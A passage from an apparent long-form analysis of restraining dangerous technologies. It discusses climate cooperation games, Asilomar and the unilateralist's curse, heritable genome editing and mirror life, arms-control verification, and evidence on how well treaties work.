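The collapse occurs because uncertainty about the threshold changes the players' incentives from those of an assurance problem to those of a prisoner's dilemma. If the threshold is known to be 150 and the other nine players have contributed 135 chips, a player who gives 15 saves everyone, including herself, from losing €15. Giving one chip fewer would save her €1 but bring on the loss. When the threshold is uncertain, each additional chip that raises the group's total between 100 and 200 reduces the chance of the loss by only one percentage point, which is worth 15 cents to each player. A player who gives a €1 chip gets those 15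 cents and the 5-cent return, so she loses 80 cents, although the group as a whole gains €2.

Better science could in principle reverse this, which would solve a problem of cooperation by technical means. In 2014 Barrett and Dannenberg tested narrower ranges of uncertainty and found that groups often succeeded once the range was small enough. The uncertainty about the climate is still large, and scientists disagree by whole degrees about how much warming would make some ice sheets collapse. Cooperation was also easier in the experiments than in real negotiations, because the players were equally rich and equally exposed, and each decided only for herself.

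### A moral storm or a fight over who pays

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner called climate change a "perfect moral storm" in a 2006 paper and a 2011 book of that title, because several problems meet in it and make each other worse. One is the collective-action problem among countries. Gardiner thinks the problem between generations is worse, because future people cannot bargain with, punish or repay those who burn fuel now. Each new generation faces the same temptation. Existing moral and political theories also give poor guidance on matters such as distant descendants and uncertain harms. These conditions encourage what Gardiner calls moral corruption. People who profit from delay find it easy to believe convenient arguments for it, such as that the science is too uncertain or that somebody else should go first.

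A variant of Milinski's game gives Gardiner some support. Jennifer Jacquet and colleagues (2013) varied the reward for reaching the target. When successful players got their money the next day, 7 of 10 groups reached it. When they had to wait seven weeks, 4 of 11 did. When the reward was planting trees that would mainly benefit future generations, none of the 11 groups did. A treaty among the players would not have helped in the last case, because they did not want the trees enough to pay for them.

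The philosopher John Broome argues that people alive today could cut emissions without making a sacrifice. They could compensate themselves by leaving less of other kinds of wealth to future people, for instance by borrowing and letting later taxpayers service the debt. Future people would inherit fewer roads but a better climate, and on balance they would be better off. Broome does not think this is the fairest arrangement, since polluters would be paid to stop. If he is right, even selfish people today could protect their interests without the inaction that harms future people, and the obstacle to cutting emissions is partly financial and institutional.

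*Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* (2020), by the political scientists Michaël Aklin and Matto Mildenberger, argues that climate policy is mainly a conflict within each country, between groups that would lose from it, such as coal companies and their workers, and groups that would gain. It rejects the view of countries as single players. Aklin and Mildenberger find little evidence that governments wait for others to act or pull back when others defect, as they would if free riding were their main fear. Finland, Sweden and Norway taxed carbon in the early 1990s, before any treaty limited emissions. When the United States abandoned Kyoto, the European Union ratified it anyway and set up a carbon market. Policies changed when the balance of power at home changed, as when a government friendlier to the fossil fuel industry took office.

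Alexander Kennard and Keith Schnakenberg replied in 2023 that this evidence cannot distinguish the two theories, and they are right about the logic. A country that ignores its neighbours' policies behaves as a prisoner's dilemma predicts. Free riding would also make carbon taxes too low everywhere, which comparing early and late movers cannot reveal. Sweden taxed carbon heavily but gave its export industries large discounts, because it feared losing business to countries without a tax.

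Aklin and Mildenberger are more convincing on which countries act and when. As the free-riding account holds, each country receives only a small fraction of the global benefit, so climate policy has weak support at home and well-organised losers can defeat it. Olson's compact minority, here the fossil fuel industry, faces a scattered majority inside each country as well as across the world. The two accounts still differ over remedies. A government worried about free riders should work on treaties and tariffs, while one that faces opposition at home should compensate coal regions and build up industries that profit from clean energy. Dustin Tingley and Michael Tomz (2014) surveyed people in 26 countries and found little support for burning less fuel only if others did the same, but considerable support for economic sanctions against heavy polluters. This is somewhat encouraging for trade penalties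 like those in the Montreal Protocol.

### Cheap solar power and batteries

In Barrett's model, a country cuts emissions alone once its own benefit from the cuts exceeds their cost, so it has no reason to free ride and needs no treaty. Cheaper solar power and batteries have brought a large part of the energy system closer to that point. The International Renewable Energy Agency puts the average cost of electricity from new large solar plants at about 4 US cents per kilowatt-hour in 2024, some 90 per cent less than in 2010. The research firm BloombergNEF reports that battery pack prices fell by more than 90 per cent over roughly the same period, to $108 per kilowatt-hour in 2025. Businesses and households buy solar panels to save money even where governments care little about the climate or have left the Paris Agreement.

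This is close to a technical solution in Hardin's sense, since people can buy cheap solar power without changing their values. But governments helped to pay for making it cheap. The price of solar panels has fallen by about 20 per cent each time the world's total production has doubled, so ten doublings cut it by 89 per cent, but somebody had to buy the expensive early panels. Japanese and German subsidies created much of the early market, and Chinese state support then helped factories to expand. Goksin Kavlak, James McNerney and Jessika Trancik estimated in 2018 that policies to stimulate the market accounted for about 60 per cent of the fall in the cost of solar modules between 1980 and 2012. German electricity customers paid for a public good that the rest of the world now enjoys, and their government did not wait for a treaty that made others share the bill. It also had domestic reasons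 to act, including a strong green movement and hopes for a new export industry.

CFC substitutes followed a similar course, in which regulation or subsidy came first and cheap technology followed. But a ban removed the CFCs, while cheap solar power has so far mostly met growing demand. Cheap solar power doesn't force anyone to close a paid-off coal plant, and if people buy less coal and oil, prices fall and other buyers may burn more. Solar panels and batteries also do little yet to cut emissions from cement, long-distance flights or cattle. Clean methods in those industries still cost more than dirty ones, so each country still gains by letting others go first.

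## Biologists' attempts to restrain their own research

Governments negotiated the treaties on weapons, ozone and climate, but biologists have themselves tried to restrain dangerous work in their field, usually without a treaty and at first without any law. They did so in the 1970s for the first experiments that combined DNA from different species, later for editing the genes of future children, and have done so since 2024 for "mirror life", which nobody yet knows how to make. A scientist who ignores such an agreement may become famous, and colleagues can often do little more than disapprove.

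### The pause of 1974 and the Asilomar conference

Recombinant DNA is genetic material joined together from different sources. By the early 1970s scientists could put it into bacteria, and some feared accidentally creating a new disease. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, postponed one of his own experiments after a colleague objected. In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to put off the experiments that worried them most until a conference could assess the risks. Several of the signatories were among the people best placed to do those experiments.

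*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) reports that the pause held until the conference met in February 1975. About 140 people, most of them molecular biologists, spent four days at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. They agreed that most of the work could resume, with stricter precautions for riskier experiments, and that a few experiments should still wait. Lawyers at the meeting warned that laboratories could be liable for accidents, which seems to have helped the scientists agree.

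In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned these conclusions into guidelines for the work it paid for. The restrictions had begun as a request, but scientists who broke the guidelines could lose their grants. Companies were exempt, though most said they would comply. Further research found less danger than the scientists had feared, and the NIH began to relax the rules within a few years.

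The pause required only a modest sacrifice. It lasted seven months and covered only some experiments, and everyone expected to resume the work. Many of the scientists also feared that Congress would impose worse restrictions if they did nothing.

Critics objected that scientists had made the decision themselves. Senator Edward Kennedy complained in 1975 that they "were making public policy" and "making it in private". The organisers had also limited the agenda to laboratory safety. They left out biological weapons, which the 1972 convention had just banned, and the genetic alteration of human beings.

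In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, took a different approach, halting the riskier experiments while a board of residents studied the matter. The board heard from scientists on both sides and early in 1977 recommended letting the work go ahead with some extra safeguards. Lay people could evidently handle the question without stopping the research, and they reached much the same answer on safety as the experts had. The critics had a stronger case about the questions the experts had left out. In 2025, *A Reset for Bioethics*, from the organisers of a summit on genome editing, still called for public deliberation that does not put science and technology first.

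### When one mistaken judgement is enough

The 1974 letter worked partly because few laboratories could do the experiments. Suppose that *n* scientists can each carry out an experiment that would do more harm than good. They all want what is best for everyone, but each has a probability *p* of wrongly judging the experiment to be good. If their errors are independent, the chance that all of them judge correctly is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance that at least one goes ahead is therefore

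1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each scientist independently has a 10 per cent chance of misjudging an experiment that should not be done and going ahead with it, the experiment happens 10 per cent of the time with one scientist, 41 per cent with five and 88 per cent with twenty. To keep the risk at 10 per cent with twenty scientists, each could make that mistake only about once in 190 times.

Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse, after the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has probably overestimated what the item is worth. In their fuller model, each person's estimate is the true value plus a random error, so *p* is higher, and the curse worse, when the harm is small compared with a typical error. If the harm is as large as a typical error (one standard deviation), each person has about a 16 per cent chance of missing it, and with four people the odds that somebody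 acts are about even. If the harm is three times as large, the chance that somebody acts is only about 3 per cent even with twenty people.

Unlike Hardin's herdsmen, the scientists in this model gain nothing by defecting. They already care only about the common good, so more altruism would not help. They need better judgement, or a rule about who decides. The formula overstates the risk when scientists read the same papers and make the same mistakes. If all twenty always erred together, the risk would stay at 10 per cent.

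The same arithmetic applies when any member of a group can block a good proposal. If each of five countries with a veto has a 10 per cent chance of misjudging it, the proposal fails 41 per cent of the time.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people acting for the common good in such a situation should become less willing to act alone (or to block alone), by enough to cancel the group's bias. They can do this by sharing evidence until they agree, or by discounting their own estimates, as a wise bidder does in an auction. They can also keep their own views but leave the decision to the group. Even letting the tallest scientist decide would bring the risk in the first example back to 10 per cent. With five scientists, a majority vote would cut it from 41 per cent to under 1 per cent. They cite the 1974 pause as an example of a group setting up a new way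 to decide together.

A rule against acting alone can also block good dissent. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, in 1971, though most of the officials with access to them would presumably have voted against the leak. The online essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* argues that acting without society's consent usually does more good than harm.

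Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the dissenters who were right better than those who did damage. They also say that past scholars may have deferred too much to authority, in which case the curse would have helped correct for that. Scientists now win prizes for being first, so deference may no longer offset the curse. These points are reasonable, but their suggestion that Ellsberg could have counted the votes of outsiders is weaker, because a dissenter who can choose the voters can justify almost anything. The case for conformity is strongest for irreversible acts, such as releasing an organism that spreads.

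### He Jiankui's experiment

Heritable genome editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm, so that the resulting child can pass the change on. Gene therapy for patients already born is not meant to affect their descendants. In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit said that it would be irresponsible to edit future children until the method was safe and society broadly agreed to it.

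In November 2018, as the second summit met in Hong Kong, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited, hoping to make them resistant to HIV. A third edited child followed. The profession had a clear norm against this, but no one was responsible for enforcing it. Some scientists abroad had known before the announcement. The Associated Press later reported that Craig Mello, an American Nobel laureate, had learned of a pregnancy that April and objected in private.

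A Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan (about $430,000), according to Scientific American's *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology’s future uses*. The charge was illegal medical practice, and China later made implanting an edited embryo a specific crime. The court found that he and two colleagues had pursued fame and profit and had forged ethical approval papers. He Jiankui said he was acting for the children's benefit. He is a good example of the unilateralist's curse if he was sincere, but if the court was right, he was an ordinary defector, and a principle of conformity addressed to well-meaning people would not have stopped him.

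Stein (2025) reported for National Public Radio that He Jiankui had gone "from repentant to defiant" after prison and vowed to resume work on edited babies. According to *The Likely Future of Heritable Human Genome Editing* (Foong, 2025), he continues to research gene editing without support from the Chinese government. Zimmer (2026) noted in the New York Times that nobody has independently assessed the health of the three children. Other scientists can therefore learn very little about safety from the experiment, though some people have taken the births as proof that the procedure is safe.

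### The ten-year moratorium and the start-ups

In May 2025, three organisations representing gene and cell therapists and their companies called for a ten-year global moratorium on heritable genome editing (Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium*, 2025). One of them, the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy, cited the lack of evidence that such editing is safe, its small number of uses and the absence of a global ethical consensus (ISCT, 2025). The call has no legal force (BioNews, *International call for moratorium on genome editing of the human germline*).

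The moratorium required these organisations to give up little. Their members treat patients who have already been born, and a scandal over edited babies could turn the public against that work too. In November 2025 the three warned that commercial ventures could undermine trust in all of genetic medicine (ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Re-affirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing*). These incentives don't weaken their case on safety, but most of the people calling for the moratorium were not the ones tempted to violate it.

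By then reporters had identified three American start-ups interested in editing embryos: Manhattan Genomics, Bootstrap Bio and Preventive. Manhattan's co-founder Cathy Tie told NPR (2025) that she wanted to work "in the light, with transparency and with good intentions". Bootstrap and Manhattan have since closed. They cited money problems and internal conflict, according to a press report reproduced by the Center for Genetics and Society, an American campaign group. Tie blamed a conflict between Manhattan's co-founders, and in March 2026 she launched a successor, Origin Genomics. Stein (2026) reported in *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* that Origin was testing its technology on cells in New York by September.

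Neither company said that it closed because of the moratorium. But norms and law may have indirectly caused their lack of money, since investors tend to avoid a business that is illegal in its home market and widely condemned. This is plausible, though Preventive raised about $30 million under the same conditions. Its backers include Brian Armstrong, the head of the cryptocurrency company Coinbase.

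American law had a more visible effect. For about a decade Congress has attached a rider to its annual spending bills that bars the Food and Drug Administration from considering clinical studies involving edited embryos. This makes it effectively illegal to start a pregnancy with one. Ben Hurlbut, who studies science and society at Arizona State University, says in Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* that the rider has "held a line". But Congress has to renew it every year, and Manhattan had lobbied to revise it. The campaign group's *Serial Entrepreneur and “Frankenstein’s” Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup* reports that Tie has also pointed to state "right to try" laws, and calls this an attempt to get round the federal ban.

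The law also applies only within national borders. Preventive reportedly considered experiments in the United Arab Emirates, and at a 2025 meeting in California one biotechnology entrepreneur suggested implanting edited embryos abroad. Bostrom and colleagues had foreseen that if every scientist defers to national law, the most permissive country decides for everyone.

Particular results are harder to attribute to the professional norm. It did not stop respected specialists from advising the start-ups, but it probably influenced what the companies promise. Origin says that it will work only in the United States and under independent ethical review, and Preventive says that it is first finding out whether editing can be safe. The norm also appears in contracts. The Broad Institute, a research centre that licenses important editing tools, says that its written licences forbid using them to alter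 the human germline (the cells that pass DNA to the next generation). A company that did so under such a licence would therefore risk breaching its contract as well as facing disapproval.

Estimates of when the technology will be ready vary widely, which is the condition for the unilateralist's curse, in which the others' caution makes no difference if the most optimistic person acts. The entrepreneur who proposed going abroad thought it would probably take 12 to 24 months, given enough money. Paula Amato, a fertility specialist who later became an adviser to Preventive, said in June 2025 that the technology was three to five years away from clinical use. The organisations behind the moratorium thought the safety research would take much more than a decade.

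The medical market for embryo editing is small because most couples at risk of passing on a serious disease can screen their embryos and choose a healthy one. Undark cites a 2019 analysis of 19 genetic disorders, which estimated that fewer than a dozen American births a year involve couples who would pass one on to every embryo. Sub-Saharan Africa may have thousands of such couples affected by sickle cell disease. A company seeking large profits in rich countries would probably have to sell enhancement, such as greater height or intelligence, if that ever proves possible. Hurlbut fears that other parents would then feel pressure to follow. Where an advantage depends on being ahead of other children, parents would face something like a prisoner's dilemma, in which each pays to keep up but none gains once everyone has done so.

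### The embryo-editing preprint of 2026

On 1 June 2026 Dieter Egli, a geneticist at Columbia University, and his colleagues posted a preprint on editing human embryos with a more precise method than He Jiankui had used. They did not intend any of the embryos for pregnancy. They avoided the large-scale damage of earlier experiments, but many embryos had a mixture of edited and unedited cells. They wrote that using the method in patients "remains premature".

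Egli broke no law, and the ten-year moratorium covers making babies, not laboratory research. But Alexis Komor, a gene-editing researcher at the University of California, San Diego, says in Scientific American that a "gentleman's agreement" had limited such work in American universities and that the Columbia team may have broken it. Researchers in China had been using the same kind of editing on embryos since 2017, so the agreement had never covered everyone who could do the work.

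For three decades, Congress has barred federal money for research that creates or destroys human embryos. As a side effect, the ban leaves the work to funders who may hope to sell the results. Egli's funders included a company that tests embryos. Nucleus Genomics, which screens embryos and advertised on the New York subway with the words "have your best baby", will support the next stage of the research. Federally funded research on people must pass an ethical review. Universities generally review privately funded embryo research too, as Columbia did, but no law requires it.

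Egli told Zimmer that scientists can provide data for a public discussion and then "let others take over". The bioethicists Emily Packard Dawson and Lainie Friedman Ross reject that division of labour in The Hastings Center's *Off Target*, arguing that publishing before peer review, amid wide press coverage, makes embryo editing look safer and more inevitable than it is. Egli can fairly answer that his results include warnings. Some of his embryos stopped developing, and he says such harm is unjustified without a medical need.

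Even so, careful research can make the unilateralist's curse worse. It increases *n*, the number of people able to act, and may increase *p* if hopeful readers mistake partial success for proof of safety. Later that month, *New human embryo editing advances require tough conversations on ethical boundaries* (Knoepfler, 2026) called for a temporary moratorium on heritable editing. *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing* (Smith and Hunt, 2026) repeated the case for waiting at least ten years.

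### The warning about mirror life

Many biological molecules could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand, but living things overwhelmingly use only one of them. A mirror organism would be made entirely of the opposite forms. If somebody made a mirror bacterium and it escaped, the immune systems of people, animals and plants might fail to recognise it, and so might the natural enemies that keep bacteria in check. The World Health Organization thinks this could plausibly be catastrophic, though such an organism is probably at least a decade away (WHO, *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life*, 2026).

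In December 2024, 38 scientists from nine countries wrote in *Science* that nobody should create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence emerged that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. Several of them had given up their own attempts to make mirror life. Ireland (2026) reports in *Danger in the mirror* that the US National Science Foundation gave $4 million to a project on mirror cells as late as 2019. The 38 scientists believe that nobody is now trying to make mirror bacteria.

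Other groups soon issued similar warnings. In 2025 participants at a conference marking fifty years since Asilomar signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee went further and recommended a precautionary global moratorium. In March 2026 the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life* found that the ability to make mirror organisms was growing and that further progress could put them within reach of more people. It called for international limits well before that happens, perhaps through a dedicated global forum.

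Falling costs matter because of the unilateralist's curse. Suppose that each group able to make a mirror bacterium has a 2 per cent chance of deciding that it should. The chance that at least one goes ahead is about 6 per cent with three such groups and 64 per cent with fifty.

None of these statements binds anyone. Several American funders have said they will not pay for research aimed at creating mirror life, but *Prevention Beats Nonproliferation* (Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman, 2025) points out that researchers may find another funder unless most of the large ones join. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British policy institute, told Ireland he was disappointed that major scientific bodies had not already declared a moratorium on work leading directly to mirror life.

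Others think it is too soon for broad restrictions. Experts convened by the UK government (2025) warned that banning everything called mirror life, including harmless single molecules, could stop useful work on medicines and materials. Gérard Escher, an adviser to the Geneva Science and Diplomacy Anticipator, wants narrow red lines rather than a sweeping global framework, according to GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026). The chemist David Perrin doubts the danger itself. In BBC Science Focus' *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, he said that the evidence that mirror bacteria could evade immune systems is weak and that drug-resistant germs are probably the greater threat.

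Apart from Perrin's doubts, most of the dispute is about how early research should stop. Some scientists would forbid making a mirror ribosome (ribosomes make a cell's proteins), while others consider it a useful tool as long as it is kept out of cells. Sebastian Oehm, who co-founded a company that works on mirror proteins, argues against setting the limit just short of disaster, because even a small violation would then put the world at risk. An earlier limit leaves room for mistakes but gives up more useful research.

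### Restraint before anyone profits

Almost nobody currently stands to gain from making a mirror bacterium. The main use scientists have suggested is producing mirror molecules for medicines, and chemists can already make such molecules without living cells. No company sells a product that needs the bacteria. A laboratory that made one first would gain little except notoriety, so there is hardly a prisoner's dilemma, and an agreement mainly has to guard against misjudgement. By contrast, Cuéllar and colleagues observe that atomic bombs already gave their owner a strategic advantage when the United Nations took up the problem of controlling them.

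Once people earn money from a technology, they become one of Olson's compact minorities, with a reason and the means to fight restrictions. Recombinant DNA was close to this stage in 1974. That November, during the pause, Stanford applied for a patent on a technique that two of the letter's signatories had invented. The patent eventually brought in more than $250 million. Berg wrote in *Nature* in 2008 that most of the scientists involved in the 1970s had worked for public institutions and could speak freely. He doubted that a similar meeting would work as well in fields with large commercial interests. AI companies considering a pause have far more money at stake than Berg's colleagues did.

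Scientists can have strong interests at stake even when there is no market. Cuéllar and colleagues warn that some may defend their own lines of research even if that work would make mirror bacteria easier to create, and they want ethicists, industry and civil society to help set the limits. Kennedy made much the same complaint about Asilomar.

Acting early also means acting with the least evidence. In what philosophers of technology call the Collingridge dilemma, a new technology is easy to control while little is known about it, but hard to control once its effects are clear. This matters more when a mistake would do more harm. A needless ban on heritable editing would deny some couples their only chance of a healthy child genetically related to both of them, whereas one on making mirror bacteria would do very little harm if research on mirror molecules could continue.

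The Centre for Long-Term Resilience is funding experiments on how immune systems respond to mirror molecules, which scientists can study without making a mirror organism. If the results support Perrin, funders could relax their rules, as the NIH did after Asilomar.

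## How often restraint has worked across technologies and treaties

People debating whether the world can restrain a dangerous technology tend to cite the same few cases, such as the atomic bomb, the ozone treaty and Asilomar. Failures and narrow rescues make good stories, but hardly anyone writes about a weapon that a ministry studied for a year and dropped. Suppose that governments try to restrain 100 technologies and succeed with 50. If historians write about 40 of the failures but only 5 of the successes, their readers will think that restraint works one time in nine. A list of treaty negotiations can create the opposite error. Diplomats rarely propose treaties they think hopeless, so the list leaves out many technologies that nobody could have restrained.

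Old forecasts offer one check on how often restraint has worked, because people made them before they knew which cases would become famous. In 1960 John F. Kennedy warned that 10, 15 or 20 countries might have a nuclear capability by the end of 1964. Five had tested a bomb by then. AI Safety Fundamentals' *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*, a set of excerpts from several authors, counts nine nuclear-armed states in 2023. Only three of them acquired the weapons after the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, and South Africa and three former Soviet republics gave theirs up. This is a large success, though no single event marks it. The treaty deserves only part of the credit, since many countries that could have built a bomb had less reason to want one because the United States had guaranteed their security.

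### Catching cheats without giving away secrets

In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe tried to avoid picking cases by examining every technology that, by their criteria, states have used in the modern era as a weapon or to carry one. They found 24, from machine guns to cyber weapons. They counted some twice because the technology had changed so much over time, for a total of 29 episodes.

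Vaynman and Volpe's theory starts from the dilemma of 1946, when inspections thorough enough to detect cheating could also have shown an enemy where to strike. They argue that two features of a technology determine how severe this dilemma is.

One factor is distinguishability, or how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use. It depends on what the equipment looks like, how people make it, where they deploy it and how quickly they could convert it. A battleship has heavy armour and large guns that no cargo ship carries, but a germ-weapons plant can look just like a vaccine plant. Inspectors need closer access when the two uses are harder to tell apart.

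The other factor is integration, or how widely armed forces and businesses use the technology. Cheap technologies with many uses are widespread, so inspectors see much that the treaty does not cover. An inspector at a drone factory may learn the weak points of other military drones, and perhaps trade secrets, whereas an inspector at a reactor learns little about a country's tanks.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
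|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | 2 episodes, including long-range missiles after 1970. Governments agreed on limits in both. | 16 episodes, including warships. Governments agreed on limits in many, with few inspections or none. |
| **Hard to tell apart** | 6 episodes, including nuclear technology. Governments agreed on limits in three. | 5 episodes, including anti-satellite weapons. Governments agreed on a limit in one. |

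Long-range missiles became easier to limit once they could be distinguished from space rockets. When the superpowers discussed a missile freeze in 1964, the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for its missiles and its space programme. American officials therefore wanted to inspect both, but the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s, space rockets had grown larger and still left from well-known launch sites, while missiles sat in hardened silos. The United States stopped asking for inspections, and the two governments agreed on limits. Better satellites helped, but American intelligence had already found the main Soviet space facilities by 1962 and still could not separate the civilian programme from the military one. Later treaties such as New START did include inspections, but their purpose was to check military forces rather than to distinguish missiles from space rockets.

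The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 capped the tonnage of battleships and aircraft carriers. They did not provide for inspections, which could have exposed other secrets in the shipyards, because intelligence services could see what kind of ship a rival was building. Combat aircraft and armoured vehicles are smaller and easier to hide, so the 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe provided for inspectors but restricted when and where they could go.

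Only someone inside an enrichment plant can tell whether its uranium is for a power station or a bomb. States accepted intrusive inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty partly because nuclear plants are separate from the rest of a country's military and industry. In 1967 West German officials feared that the Soviet Union would use the inspectors for industrial espionage, but they worried only about nuclear technology. They also saw that inspections could reassure Moscow that West Germany was not building a bomb.

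Vaynman and Volpe call the remaining combination, technologies with many uses that are hard to tell apart, a "dead zone" for arms control. Satellites entered it in the 1970s. By then armed forces and businesses relied on satellites for many purposes, and a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it. The Soviet Union wanted a ban on anti-satellite weapons to cover the American Space Shuttle. American officials refused, and they suspected the Soviet Union of hiding weapons on its own satellites. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that nobody could verify a comprehensive ban, and that the disclosures from inspections could create "an unacceptable risk".

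Three rounds of talks on these weapons failed between 1978 and 1989, yet the same two governments signed missile treaties in 1979 and 1987. This is the strongest evidence for the theory, because the rivals and the period were the same and the technology was different.

### How far the codings can be trusted

Vaynman and Volpe published a codebook, but much of their coding still depends on judgement. They graded each feature only as high or low, and when the signs conflicted, they decided case by case which mattered most. They also chose the dates when a technology changed category, already knowing what the diplomats had achieved.

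Their handling of the biological weapons ban is hard to defend. It is the only agreement in the dead zone, and they count it as support for the theory because it lacks adequate verification. If a missing treaty and a badly verified one both support the theory, very little could count against it. The dead zone also contains only five technologies. One of them is motor vehicles, and it is hard to see what rival states would have gained by limiting those.

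The sample also covers only weapons that states acquired, so it can show which weapons governments managed to limit, but not how often they considered a weapon and decided against having it.

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone. Any sign of a military purpose would lie deep in a system's code, so inspectors would need access to its inner workings. States would refuse, because similar AI will run in so many other weapons and products. They conclude that efforts to control AI will face "insurmountable challenges".

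Their data do not fully support that conclusion. They excluded technologies, such as microprocessors and electricity, that merely enable or improve other weapons, and they describe AI as an enabling technology. Their theory also assumes that a treaty forbids a military use while allowing the civilian one. A cap on the computing power used to train any single model would apply to both, so inspectors would not have to determine what the model was for. The Acheson-Lilienthal consultants sought the same advantage when they proposed to forbid all private uranium mines. But a cap would also burden civilian users, and inspectors in a data centre could still learn secrets.

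Vaynman and Volpe favor restricting how states use such technologies over restricting what they own. Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018) contains some evidence on this. In the Second World War, Germany did not use poison gas against enemies who could retaliate with gas, while Japan used it against China, which had no gas. Scharre thinks the rule held in Europe because each side feared retaliation and because "no gas" is so simple. Britain and Germany also tried to avoid bombing civilians, but they had no equally clear rule to follow, and the attempt failed.

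Scharre finds that complete bans have generally held better than complicated rules about use, which makes Vaynman and Volpe's advice less promising. It would also let states respond only after the damage was done, as they admit. That may be tolerable for a hacked power station, but not for a technology that could cause a catastrophe the first time it is used.

### What 53 treaties achieved

A signed treaty may still change nothing. In 2022 the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the first systematic review of treaties' effects, by Steven Hoffman, Mathieu Poirier and colleagues. According to Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, they searched about 24,000 records and found 224 relevant studies, of which about 82 gave enough detail to combine the results. They analysed 53 treaties.

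Only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. The researchers found no measurable benefit from treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues or security. Some may have done harm. In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman report that studies linked the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child to increases in child labour. They suggest that repressive governments sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic rewards and face few consequences for breaking them.

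Enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, was the only design choice that seemed to help treaties outside trade and finance. Provisions for complaints, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference. This pattern is what the prisoner's dilemma would predict, and it fits the Montreal Protocol's trade ban.

However, the evidence on enforcement is very thin. Down To Earth's *More harm than good* reports that nine of the 20 trade and finance treaties had enforcement mechanisms, as did two of the five environmental ones and none of the other 28. Outside trade and finance, the finding compares two environmental treaties with 31 others, and those two may have done better for reasons other than enforcement. The sample contained no security treaty with an enforcement mechanism, so it cannot show whether one would help. Trade treaties worked with or without enforcement, perhaps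 because a country that breaks one can expect its partners to close their markets.

The review covered only treaties among more than two countries, so it excluded the missile agreements between Washington and Moscow. To put all results on a common scale, the researchers divided each estimate by its standard error, a measure of its uncertainty. On that scale, a small effect measured precisely can score as high as a large one measured roughly. Security treaties are also difficult to assess because they succeed when a war or a weapon never appears, and such absences are much harder to count than exports.

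Human rights treaties mostly address a different problem. A government that tortures prisoners seldom does so for fear that its neighbours will get ahead, so a treaty's failure to stop torture is weak evidence of whether rivals can agree on restraint that would benefit them both.

Treaties negotiated by smaller groups seemed to do better, as Olson would have expected. Estimated effects were also larger when measured soon after countries signed than when measured at later stages. Poirier and Hoffman think the negotiations themselves may change how governments behave. But governments may just as well have agreed to do what they already intended, as Murdoch and Sandler suspected of the first ozone cuts.

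### Lists of technologies that nobody pursued

Weapons databases and treaty reviews miss technologies that people quietly left undeveloped. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, argued that such cases are common and that technology does not follow an inevitable path. Most possible inventions never get made, and while many of these are worthless, some look extremely valuable.

Katja Grace's research group has since looked for examples. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases where somebody could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back out of concern for harms that would fall on others. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three that the group has investigated:

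| Technology | Estimated value given up | Why people held back |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate) | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Scientists and environmental groups opposed the necessary experiments |
| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | Local opposition grew into national movements, helped by accidents |
| Vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives during COVID-19 | Ethics boards answer for harm they allow, but not for deaths from delay |

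These figures are rough, and the first assumes that geoengineering would work. If the third is even nearly right, restraint led to a great many deaths, so the fact that many technologies were held back does not show that holding them back was wise. AI Impacts also names cases it has not investigated, including fracking, genetically modified crops and airships.

*Paths Untaken* (2022), Matthijs Maas's essay for Verfassungsblog, makes a similar case about strategically promising technologies that states delayed, abandoned or never built, though many people at the time thought them inevitable. Maas has gathered about 160 possible examples but says many need much more analysis.

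Some of these technologies may have been less attractive than they look. Gietelink Oldenziel raised this objection in a reply to Maas, using the example of electric cars. The energy that batteries could store for their weight or size rose about fivefold between 1990 and 2020 alone, so for most of the twentieth century an electric car was probably just a worse car. This is an alternative to the explanation that electric cars lost out early because buyers thought petrol engines more masculine. Airships may also have been less attractive than they look, since aeroplanes were faster.

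The more convincing cases are those where one country held back and a similar one went ahead. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987 and Germany decided in 2011 to close its reactors, while France went on getting most of its electricity from nuclear power. Two rich countries therefore turned down a technology that was evidently useful. But they did not need anyone else's agreement, because a neighbour's reactors posed no military threat to them. A state that gives up a decisive weapon alone can be threatened by rivals that keep it.

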